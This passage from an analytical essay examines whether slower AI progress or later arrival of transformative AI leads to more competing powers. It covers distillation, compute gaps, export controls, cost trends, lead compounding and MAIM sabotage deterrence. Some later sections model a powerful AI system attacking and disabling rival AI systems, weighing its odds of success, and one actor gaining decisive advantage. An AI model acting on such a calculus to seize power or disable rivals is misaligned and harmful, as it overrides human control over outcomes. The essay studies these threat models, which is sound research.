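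Followers can also train on a rival's outputs, which is loosely called distillation. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process, are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1 model, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. It guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Followers cannot start distilling a model until the leader gives outsiders access to it, and they then need time to collect outputs and train on them. If releases slow down, followers have longer to learn from each one.

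Theft could be even faster, since a thief who copied a model's weights would have the leader's model that day, however long the leader had spent on it. The delay would depend on how long it took to defeat the leader's security. A longer takeoff gives thieves more attempts, but also gives defenders more time to prepare. DW (2026) reports accusations of intellectual property theft amid China's rapid progress, but accusations do not show how many months any theft saved.

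More efficient algorithms may not help followers catch up with the leader. If a method halves the compute needed for a given result and everyone adopts it, a company with ten times as much compute still has ten times as much. Some methods, including the transformer design behind modern language models, save more compute at larger scales and so favour the leader. New algorithms also come from research, so slowing research everywhere delays them for followers too. DeepSeek has made advances of its own, but Epoch AI sees no reason to expect companies with little compute to innovate faster than those with a lot.

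### What keeps followers behind

Epoch AI considers scarce compute the largest obstacle. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Its spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

Countries differ as much as companies do. About 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) estimates that Europe hosts about 5% of the world's AI compute and that its companies trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. However, the companies that own compute are not always the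 ones that use it to develop AI, since developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of theirs.

A slower takeoff gives followers time to add compute, but this narrows the gap only if their compute grows faster than the leader's. If a leader starts with ten times a follower's compute, and the leader's compute grows fourfold a year while the follower's grows threefold, the ratio rises to about 13 to 1 after one year and 18 to 1 after two.

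How far Chinese companies are behind depends heavily on American export controls. Epoch AI expects the Chinese chipmaker Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. It estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much as Nvidia. A takeoff that lasted six months longer would do little to narrow this gap, but one that lasted ten years might give China time to build its own chip supply.

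Looser export controls or smuggling could give China more computing power sooner than its own chip production would. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million chips.

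Secrecy and unreleased models also delay followers. A follower that learns from the leader's releases has to wait for them, so each extra month that the leader keeps a model private can add a month to the follower's lag. This is a delay in calendar time, but the leader controls its length. A leader that slows its research and stops publishing could therefore keep its followers just as far behind.

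The leader can use its own AI to do AI research. Of the reasons followers are behind, this is the one most closely tied to AI progress, and a company with more chips can do more of this research. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged the effect noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. The gap in capability could then widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same. A slowdown that limits this kind of research would remove much of the leader's advantage. A slowdown caused by an electricity shortage might leave the advantage intact, because the leader would still have more AIs doing research than anyone else.

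### The record from 2023 to 2026

The past four years offer a rough test of whether followers' delays shrink in proportion as AI progress speeds up. Epoch AI found that the top score on the Epoch index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. If delays did shrink in proportion, lags in months should have fallen by nearly half.

Followers' lags, measured in months, did not shrink when AI progress accelerated. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models trailed by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months in early 2026. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, and CAISI, using a different method, estimated a lag of eight months in April 2026. The comparisons are imperfect because the earlier periods include months both before and after the acceleration. Still, they fit the view that the time needed to copy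 the leader is mostly a fixed number of months, even when progress speeds up.

Another explanation is that compute held the lags steady. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese companies has not changed much, and that this has kept the capability gap about the same. Export controls may also have lengthened Chinese lags while better copying shortened them. The record covers a period of acceleration, so it gives only indirect evidence about what followers would do in a slowdown.

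As progress sped up, the group close behind the leaders seems to have grown. When CAISI (2025) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, it found an increasing number of Chinese companies at China's frontier. By late May 2026, at least eight developers, five American and three Chinese, had matched or beaten the score of OpenAI's o3, released 13 months earlier. The group at the very top stayed small. Every model to set the frontier from 2023 to 2025 was American, and Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier companies against a changing group of dozens in China. Faster progress therefore did not reduce the number of close competitors, though rapidly growing investment may have kept some companies competing that would otherwise have dropped out.

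Progress on the Epoch index sped up after April 2024, so each month of lag came to mean a larger gap in capability. A seven-month lag equaled about 4 points at the earlier pace and about 8 at the later one. If the lags of 2026 remained the same when AI became transformative, a six-month takeoff would probably include several American companies and no Chinese ones, while a twelve-month takeoff would include companies from both countries.

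## Whether a later arrival of transformative AI brings in more actors

If transformative AI arrives in 2040 instead of 2028, how far each actor trails the leader in 2026 will be a poor guide to who is close behind when it arrives. Some of today's companies will no longer exist, new ones will have started, and the cost of building AI will have changed. If "slower" means "later", Premise 1 depends on these changes allowing more actors to reach transformative AI.

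In *(Or, is coordination easier in a long timeline?)*, Eli Tyre (2019) asked readers of the forum LessWrong whether teams able to build human-level AI would find it easier or harder to agree not to build it as years pass. Two of Tyre's reasons why it might get harder concern the number of teams. First, computing gets cheaper every year, so more groups can afford a project that needs a lot of it. Second, the number of well-funded teams grows. Tyre was fairly confident that if anyone succeeded within a year it would be DeepMind, but expected many more strong teams and no such clear leader 15 years later. One reader added that impressive demonstrations would draw in still more actors, perhaps including the US government through a second Manhattan Project.

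Tyre also noted that cheaper computing would make no difference if $10,000 of rented computing was already enough to build transformative AI in 2019 and only the method was missing, because cost would not have been keeping anyone out.

Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, considered a more extreme case, in which a very large number of people can build dangerous AI before anyone can build safe AI. Bergal thought this particularly likely if safe AI is considerably harder to build, because costs would keep falling in the years between the first dangerous system and the first safe one. The large number of people would matter only if the first groups able to build dangerous AI held back or had a long takeoff. Otherwise one of those groups would have superhuman AI before many others could build dangerous AI.

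In *AGI Timelines in Governance*, Siméon Campos (posting as simeon_c, 2022) estimated how conditions would differ if transformative AI arrived before or after 2030. For an early arrival, Campos gave an 85% probability that the builder would be an organization already trying in 2022, because newcomers would lack the code and tricks that incumbents had built up, and a 60% probability that computing would still be centralized. For a late arrival, Campos gave a 90% probability that more companies would be in the race, 90% that there would be more chip suppliers, 80% that some governments would take part, and 85% that China would be more likely to lead than before 2030. Campos thought it plausible that more than 50 companies would be in the race by 2030, up from fewer than 15.

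### What has happened since

Tyre was right about DeepMind's lead, which disappeared in much less than 15 years. According to Epoch AI, five labs made up the frontier of AI compute in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta's superintelligence lab, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and SpaceXAI's predecessor, xAI, in 2023, so two of the five did not exist when Tyre asked the question.

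xAI is also a problem for Campos's reasoning about newcomers. It started a few months after Campos's post and had joined the five best-equipped developers within three years. The 85% forecast itself still looks good, because OpenAI and Anthropic, which now trade the record on Epoch AI's index, were both trying in 2022. So does the bet on centralized computing, with Nvidia still far ahead of Huawei.

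Whether 50 companies are "in the race" depends on how close to the leaders a company must be to count. Dozens of Chinese companies train large models, but only a small group of developers worldwide is close to the leaders. The crowd of actors Bergal described has not appeared either. Anyone can download a strong model, but training one that leads the field costs billions of dollars. Campos's forecasts for governments and for China cannot be scored before 2030.

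### The falling cost of a fixed capability

OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train its language model GPT-2 in 2019. By January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could train a slightly better one for about $73, according to figures quoted by Willison (2026). The cost fell by an average of 2.5-fold per year over those seven years. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the larger model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which would be a 3.2-fold fall per year.

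The cost of a given AI capability falls because chips improve and because algorithms need fewer operations. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the gain in chip performance per dollar at 1.49-fold a year since 2023. For algorithms, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a threefold gain a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024. Together, the two gains cut the cost by a factor of about 4.5 each year.

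If a capability first costs *C* and its cost falls by a factor *f* each year, an organization that can spend *B* can afford it after

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln *f* years.

The number of actors this implies depends on how budgets are distributed. Suppose the richest developer can spend $10 billion on a training run and the *n*th richest can spend 1/*n* of that, so the tenth richest can spend $1 billion and the thousandth $10 million. If a capability costs $10 billion at first and its cost falls by a factor of *f* each year, *fᵗ* organizations can afford it after *t* years.

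| Yearly fall in cost | Years until ten organizations can afford it | Years until a thousand can |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 4.5-fold | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 3.0 |

These times depend on the assumed budgets. If money were much more concentrated, so that the tenth-richest developer had only $100 million and the thousandth $10,000, every time would double. If instead every budget doubled each year, a threefold annual fall in cost would bring in ten organizations after 1.3 years and a thousand after 3.9.

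Followers can also save money by learning from the leader. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research computing in 2024, but only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of the models it released. A follower that knew what worked could skip much of the rest. A full tenfold saving would equal about two years of waiting if costs fell threefold a year, and the follower would get it whenever the knowledge leaked.

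Small developers seem to gain less from better algorithms than these averages suggest. An earlier estimate was that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) removed innovations from small models to measure how much compute each had saved. Even combined with estimates from other research, these savings explained less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, or about 1.5-fold a year. Much of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than its predecessor to reach one level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one.

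With chips improving 1.49-fold a year, costs fall a thousandfold in 5.3 years at the average rate of algorithmic progress and in about 8.5 years at the small-scale rate. The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the size of the gap between the two rates at today's scale is an extrapolation. But Karpathy's 2.5-fold annual fall in cost for GPT-2, a small model by current standards, is close to the slower overall rate.

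### The rising cost of the frontier

An advance that lets a small developer train last year's best model also lets a rich one train something better. Pilz and colleagues call the first the access effect and the second the performance effect. Together, they spread a capability to more developers while the biggest spenders stay ahead. The exception is a task with a performance ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits. Programs passed 99% accuracy on that task in the early 2000s, which left the leaders almost nothing to gain. The first owner of transformative AI can go on to superhuman AI, so the exception doesn't apply.

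The leading AI companies have also spent more each year. Epoch AI found that the cost of frontier training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and its latest figure is 3.5-fold. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so they could not match such spending from sales.

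Using the best models has also become more expensive, which matters to an actor that wants thousands of copies doing research. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of running models on standard tests. The price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the price of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the same pattern across the industry, where computing gets cheaper but usage grows faster than prices fall, so total spending keeps rising.

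The number of developers who can lead may therefore shrink while the number who can reach a level the frontier has already passed grows rapidly. Suppose budgets are spread as before and a frontier run now costs $1 billion, which ten developers can pay. Each year, every budget doubles, the cost of a frontier run grows 3.5-fold, and the cost of matching today's frontier falls by two-thirds. After two years, a frontier run costs about $12 billion, which only three developers can pay, while matching today's frontier costs about $110 million, which 360 can pay.

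Counts of real models are partly consistent with this. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, report that the number of notable models trained with more than 10²³ operations rose from 2 in 2020 to 54 in 2023. Over the same four years, the number trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest model was 7, 19, 16 and 11. They forecast that the number within a tenth of the largest model will stay at about 15 a year through 2028, while the total above 10²⁵ operations rises from 23 to 165.

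The forecast of a steady 15 is weaker evidence than it looks, because its assumptions prevent the count from growing with total spending. Kumar and Manning assume that models near the frontier always get about 90% of training compute, and they draw the largest model's share from the same range every year. The historical counts do not depend on these assumptions and also show no steady rise, but they are counts of models, and one developer may have trained several.

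Which of the two trends applies to transformative AI depends on why it is late. If developers are waiting until they can afford enough compute, the richest will get there first, when hardly anyone else can pay, whatever the year. If they are waiting for a new method, chips get cheaper in the meantime, so more developers may be able to afford the method once someone finds it. Suppose it needs $10 billion of computing at 2027 prices. If it is found that year, one developer in the example can pay for it. By 2031, better chips have cut the price to $2 billion, and five developers can pay even if no budget has grown. How many of them become actors then depends on how fast the method spreads.

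Spending at the frontier also cannot keep growing at its current rate for long. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling every year. At that rate, it would grow from $50 billion in 2026 to $4 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of US GDP. Once the leaders' spending levels off, followers whose budgets are still growing can narrow the gap. So a delay of two or three years during the boom might well reduce the number of actors, while a delay of fifteen years would more probably increase it.

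### Late arrival and long takeoff

A later date could also add actors indirectly, because takeoff might then last longer. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which compares full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045, gives two reasons to expect a longer takeoff. First, the fast software loop will probably be automated before the slower loops of chip design and chip production, so an early intelligence explosion would run mostly on software and a late one mostly on new factories. Second, AI that is hard to improve both arrives later and takes off more slowly.

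The argument from feedback loops is incomplete, since a late arrival of transformative AI suggests a slow takeoff only if weak software improvement caused the delay. Software improvement will still be possible in 2045, and AI that automates research that year could start on it at once, with far more chips than in 2027.

The argument from difficulty is sounder, but it relies on a late arrival being evidence that AI is hard to improve, which it isn't if the delay has another cause. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to improve. If it is easy, there is an 80% chance that AI research is automated by 2030, and the takeoff is short. If it is hard, the chance is 20%, and the takeoff is long. If 2030 passes without automation, the chance of a long takeoff rises from 50% to 80%. But if governments had stopped all development in 2027, the wait would provide no evidence about difficulty,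 and the chance would still be 50%.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) supports this distinction with a model of when AI progress would keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips and human researchers. Each doubling of cumulative research effort has to yield more than one doubling in the contribution to research from both the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research that AI gets out of each unit of compute (its efficiency). Tadepalli's best estimates are 3.45 doublings for the first and 1.07 for the second, so the second is barely enough. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of the simulations. That share is zero in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves most slowly and 85% in the fifth where it improves fastest.

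Tadepalli's conditions don't include the calendar date or the number of chips, so a delay caused by a treaty or a war leaves the odds of an explosion unchanged. A delay caused by slow improvement in efficiency makes an explosion less likely.

More chips would speed up research once it was automated, and they may also let developers use the results sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that if new algorithms help mainly in very large training runs, even much better ones will bring only limited advances until developers have enough compute to use them. A company that automated research in 2028 might have to wait for new data centres, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest take about two years to build. A company that did so in 2040 might already have the data centres it needed. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year,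 and five more years at that rate would multiply it by almost 100. A delay that stops AI research but lets chip production continue could therefore shorten the takeoff and give followers less time to catch up.

Forethought's two estimators disagree about how much a later date would spread power. One put the chance that some country gains a decisive strategic advantage at 90% for automation by 2027, 75% for 2035 and 60% for 2045. The other's separate guesses for the United States and China add up to 95%, 85% and 85%. By the second estimator's numbers, a delay from 2035 to 2045 would leave the chance of dominance by one country unchanged, but China would become more likely than the United States to be that country, at 50% against 35%. Forethought describes these estimates as rough.

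### What foreign-policy experts expect by 2035

*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal at the Council on Foreign Relations, reports on 362 responses collected between April 30 and June 16, 2026. Brandt and Segal asked how many actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035, on a sliding scale from two or three to dozens. Of the respondents, 46% expected the capability to stay concentrated and 54% expected it to spread. The answers clustered toward both ends, and only 10% fell in the middle fifth of the scale.

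Brandt and Segal suggest that respondents may disagree about whether more compute will keep producing better models, or may understand the spread of frontier AI differently. The second explanation fits the two cost trends. A respondent who pictures dozens of countries training models as good as today's best could be describing the same 2035 as one who pictures three companies far ahead of them, even though the question described the frontier as a moving target. Respondents also thought particular events could change the result, with more than 65% saying that a major open-source release would spread the capability and more than 60% saying that nationalizing a leading lab would concentrate it.

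The 54% is limited evidence because Brandt and Segal did not aim for a representative sample. They recruited by email among the Council's own members and a network of partner institutes. Of those who gave their details, 84% were based in North America. While 73% rated themselves familiar or deeply familiar with international relations, only 39% did so for the technical side of AI. Brandt and Segal did not ask when transformative AI would arrive, so the answers concern how the number of frontier developers will change over nine years, whether or not transformative AI has arrived by then.

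The share of respondents who expected concentration differed greatly by age. It was 61% among those aged 35 to 49, 53% among those aged 50 to 64, and 32% among those 65 or older. The oldest group was the largest, at 41% of those who gave their age. If the sample had included half as many of them, a majority would no longer have expected spreading.

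## Why several actors may still end with one in charge

Just over half of Brandt and Segal's respondents expect frontier AI to spread widely by 2035. Even if they are right, one country could still end up able to overrule the rest. According to Premise 2, having more actors at the transformative level makes a multipolar outcome more likely. Whether it does depends mainly on how the leader's advantage changes after the others reach that level.

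### Kokotajlo's argument and its mistake

Paul Christiano expected the future to be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". People who agreed with him often inferred that no single project could dominate, because innovations would spread through trade and theft, and coalitions would form against any leader. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's picture but still gave at least a 30% chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

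Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. No state ever got 30 years ahead of all its contemporaries. But if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, 30 years' worth takes four months to three years, and technology companies often have leads of that length.

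Kokotajlo argued that a project could get this far ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. In his model, each project decides whether to publish its discoveries or hoard them. The leader can use everything that others publish as well as its own secrets, so it pulls further ahead of the runner-up. Leaks would reduce this advantage, but he expected leaks and spying to increase much less than tenfold, because AI projects would still consist of ordinary people in ordinary institutions.

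Readers questioned the historical evidence. American forces in Afghanistan faced opponents whose serious weapons mostly dated from before 1989, yet the invasion ended in political defeat. The German army of 1939, sent back to 1910 in one of Kokotajlo's examples, might have run out of fuel because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied it.

Another reader pointed out that the 30-year figure came from great powers, which already had a large share of the world's resources. A project that spends $1 billion a year is about 1/100,000 of the world economy, so it would have to double about 17 times to match the rest of the world. Kokotajlo answered that Cortés landed in Mexico with a tiny force and ruled it within three years. The gap has narrowed since 2019. OpenAI's $50 billion for computing in 2026 is about 1/2,000 of the world economy, so 11 doublings would be enough.

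Christiano objected that companies let others use their technology because customers pay, and the income funds more research. A project that hoards its discoveries gives up that income. Kokotajlo conceded that in a rapidly growing economy, investors rich enough to fund the leading project one year might be too poor to do so a few years later. Christiano also argued that if computing power matters most, a project with more of it than everyone else combined would already be a large part of the world economy, and so more like a coalition of states than a company. But he agreed that a major world power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up.

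The two agreed about large states but disagreed about companies. One way around the money problem is to sell the use of a technology without revealing how it works, as AI companies do with their models. This only partly protects their secrets, because rivals can train on the models' outputs.

Kokotajlo later found a more basic mistake, which he said the critics of his original post had missed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in discoveries with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 secret discoveries and the rest of the world makes 100 discoveries a year. A rival needs a year to reach the leader's current position. If the world speeds up to 1,000 discoveries a year, the same 100 secrets give a lead of only about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 secrets.

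Kokotajlo compares the projects to identical cars accelerating up a ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, however, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the time between them shrinks greatly. Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong. Keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

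Kokotajlo's revised view still leaves two routes to dominance. A company could use its AI to gain control of its own government, for example through lobbying, without having to defeat it. Takeoff could also be uneven. He thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

A rough calculation supports the 30% figure. If takeoff lasts three years and progress is 30 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, the world makes as much progress as it would have made in 90 years at the old speed. A company that makes and hoards 10% of that progress, while everyone else publishes, finishes 9 years ahead, measured at the old speed. One that hoards 30% finishes 27 years ahead, close to Kokotajlo's 30 years. But if its nearest rival hoards 20%, its lead over that rival is only 9 years. A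 second strong actor can therefore prevent dominance even if both are far ahead of everyone else.

However, the correction may go too far. It implies that lags shrink when progress that is mostly public speeds up, but the lags of Chinese and open-weight models did not shrink when AI progress sped up in 2024.

### What a fixed lag is worth

If capability doubles every *D* months, an actor with a lead of *L* months is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as its rival. A six-month lead makes it 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year and 64 times if it doubles every month.

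| Capability doubles every | Lead from a 1-month lag | Lead from a 3-month lag | Lead from a 6-month lag |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 months | 1.06 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 month | 2 | 8 | 64 |

A leader can thus gain power over its rivals even as its lead in time shrinks. In the scenario that Kokotajlo described in 2019, the leading company starts a year ahead, and its lead narrows to six months halfway through the takeoff. If capability doubled yearly at the start and monthly by then, the leader's advantage in capability would have grown from a factor of 2 to a factor of 64.

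When progress is slow, a follower with a given time lag is less far behind in capability. This is the best argument for premise 2 when "slower" means a longer takeoff. However, a leader with 64 times the capability would not necessarily have 64 times the power. It might have 64 times as many AI researchers but still need factories to build the weapons they design.

### How slow leads compound

A long takeoff also gives small differences in growth more time to compound. Suppose two economies both have transformative AI and start at the same size, but one grows by 150% a year and the other by 100%. After one year, the first is 25% larger. After ten years, it is about 9.3 times as large (1.25¹⁰), and the second produces less than a tenth of their combined output.

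Two countries growing at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes, so one can outgrow the other only if their growth rates differ. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson, 2025) considers a period in which growth keeps speeding up. Suppose the leader's output doubles in a year, then in six months, then in three, and so on, while a follower takes the same path six months later. The leader's economy is 1.4 times as large as the follower's after a year, and twice as large after 18 months. After 23 months it is more than seven times as large, although the lag is still six months.

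If such growth lasted long enough, the leader could eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. According to Forethought's summary, this would happen only if the leading country was trying hard to outgrow the others. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with industrialization, which made some economies grow faster than the rest. The paper describes a plan for American dominance, but the plan includes exporting AI technology, which could help other countries keep up.

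When Davidson's piece appeared on LessWrong as *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one reader added that once AIs do the research, no human will know the important secrets, so there will be nobody to leak them or spy on them from inside. On that view, even a small nation with a head start of years, or maybe months, could outgrow everyone else if the others neither attacked it nor imposed a very strict trade embargo.

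A lead can also compound without growth that speeds up. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for RAND, models two gaps between a leader and a follower, one in the quality of their AI and one in how widely they use it. Each gap tends to close on its own, because technology spreads and markets fill up. But wider use produces data that improve the AI, and better AI leads to wider use. Let *β* and *ρ* be the strengths of these two effects, and let *a* and *b* be the yearly rates at which the quality gap and the usage gap would close by themselves. When chips are plentiful, the lead grows if

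*βρ* > *ab*.

For example, if the gaps would close at 15% and 20% a year, *ab* is 0.03. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.15, their product is 0.0225 and the lead fades. If they are both 0.2, their product is 0.04 and the lead eventually grows without limit, but very slowly because the product is just above the threshold. The gap (measured as the logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower) then takes about 26 years to double. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.5, it doubles in about two years.

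Nobody has measured these effects for transformative AI, so Sytsma tried values of *β* and *ρ* from 0 to 1. In some simulations the follower caught up, and in others a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. A leader that spent its extra income on more chips could turn a chip shortage into a barrier, so a shortage did not guarantee that the follower would catch up. The follower resisted much more effectively while the gap was still small. The model assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly and that nobody loses control of it.

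### Attack, defence and lag

The economic route to dominance could take years. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein instead study what happens if the first powerful AI system attacks the second as soon as it can. Their simplest model has four quantities: the time each system takes to become able to act, the time needed to prepare an attack, the time needed to build a defence, and the second system's lag. The attack permanently disables the second system unless the defence is ready first.

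Both systems take the same time to become able to act, so that time cancels out. The outcome is unipolar if

*attack time* < *lag* + *defence time*.

Suppose the second system is four months behind the first, an attack takes three months to prepare, and a defence takes one. If the first system can act from month 0, its attack comes in month 3. The second system cannot begin its defence until month 4 and would finish in month 5. The outcome is unipolar, even though two actors reached transformative AI.

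Now suppose that attacks and defences both take three times as long, while the lag is still four months. The second system begins its defence in month 4 and finishes in month 7, two months before the attack, so the outcome is multipolar. But followers that are 9 and 20 months behind would finish their defences too late, in months 12 and 23. Of the four actors that reach transformative AI, only two would keep power.

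In this model, slower development helps the follower only if it makes attacks take longer relative to the lag. With the numbers above, attacks and defences must both take more than twice as long for the follower to survive. If the lag grows in the same proportion, slowing down does not change the outcome. If defences take longer to prepare than attacks, no slowdown can save the follower.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that attackers will often have the advantage. In cyber conflict, an attacker needs to find only one flaw the defender has missed. If a system has ten flaws and each side finds one at random, the attacker has a 90% chance of finding one the defender missed. If the defender finds nine, that chance falls to 10%, so heavy spending favours defence. They give a unipolar outcome a probability of at least 92% in a case where the lag is months, attacks and defences take days, and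 defences are about twice as quick as attacks.

An AI that could win might still choose not to attack. Suppose the leading AI values victory at 1, peaceful coexistence at 0.6 and a failed attack at 0. It attacks only if its chance of success is above 60%, so it would attack a single rival that it had an 80% chance of defeating. But if it faced four rivals, with an independent 80% chance against each, its chance of defeating them all would be 41%, and it would not attack. This supports premise 2, as does Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's finding that an AI unsure whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself.

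The result is sensitive to the numbers. If a failed attack is worth 0.5 because the rivals barely retaliate, the leader attacks whenever its chance of success exceeds 20%, even against all four. The chances of success against each rival also may not be independent. If all four run software with the same flaw, one attack could disable them all, and their number would not protect them.

The model covers AI systems that fight one another and leaves out bargaining. A reader of the draft also expected more realistic models to favour the leader, which could use its extra information and resources in many ways besides a single attack. States, however, start with armies and nuclear weapons, so they have some defence before any AI takes off.

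### How rivals could hold back a fast leader

A fast takeoff could end with several powers if rivals stopped the leader in time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. They could begin by covertly interfering with training runs, then escalate to cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres. If each state expected this, none would try to dominate.

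The most common objection is that rivals would not know when to act. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a line that states should not cross. But MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that it might be too late to act by then, and that a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Inspections would help, but a state that cannot see violations will find it hard to threaten its rival into accepting inspections. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that states will find it harder to observe one another's progress than the proposal assumes.

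Critics also doubt that sabotage would work. The Stuxnet worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state threatened with sabotage gains little by giving in, because halting its programme would leave it about as badly off as losing the programme to sabotage.

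Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections give rivals months or years between automated research and superintelligence. Large data centres are hard to hide underground, and the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that deterrence can work without precise red lines, as it does against cyberattacks on the American power grid. They think the race to superintelligence itself creates the danger of a mistaken attack, which would exist even without MAIM.

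Wildeford is another critic, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja report that he and Oscar Delaney question whether any state could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. The table of lags shows how this could happen if capability comes to double every month.

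A delay may be all that a follower needs, so the objection that sabotage only delays AI matters less for the number of powers than for preventing superintelligence, where it is serious. In the unipolar example above, the leader attacks in month 3 and the follower's defence is ready in month 5. If sabotage delays the leader by three months, its attack comes in month 6 and the follower survives. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly.

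Sabotage has to come early enough to delay a rival, however. If spies need a month to notice that a rival has automated its research and leaders need another month to approve an attack, sabotage can affect a takeoff that lasts eight months but not one that lasts three weeks. MAIM is therefore least reliable in very fast takeoffs, which most favour a single winner.

Nuclear deterrence can work even if rivals notice nothing in advance, as long as enough of their weapons survive to retaliate. To overcome this deterrent, a leader with superintelligence would have to find or block almost all of those weapons. If a rival has 300 warheads and the leader can stop 99% of them, three still get through. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that superintelligence could stop an even larger share, for example with advanced missile defences and highly destructive cyberweapons.

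Mazarr thinks this is unlikely because he expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, without a moment when one country could impose its will. He argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM makes striking first official policy. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and that each make its own systems harder to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also prioritise resilience, along with ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. If resilience works, a country that falls behind in AI could still prevent others from imposing their will on it.

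### The first developer as a world government

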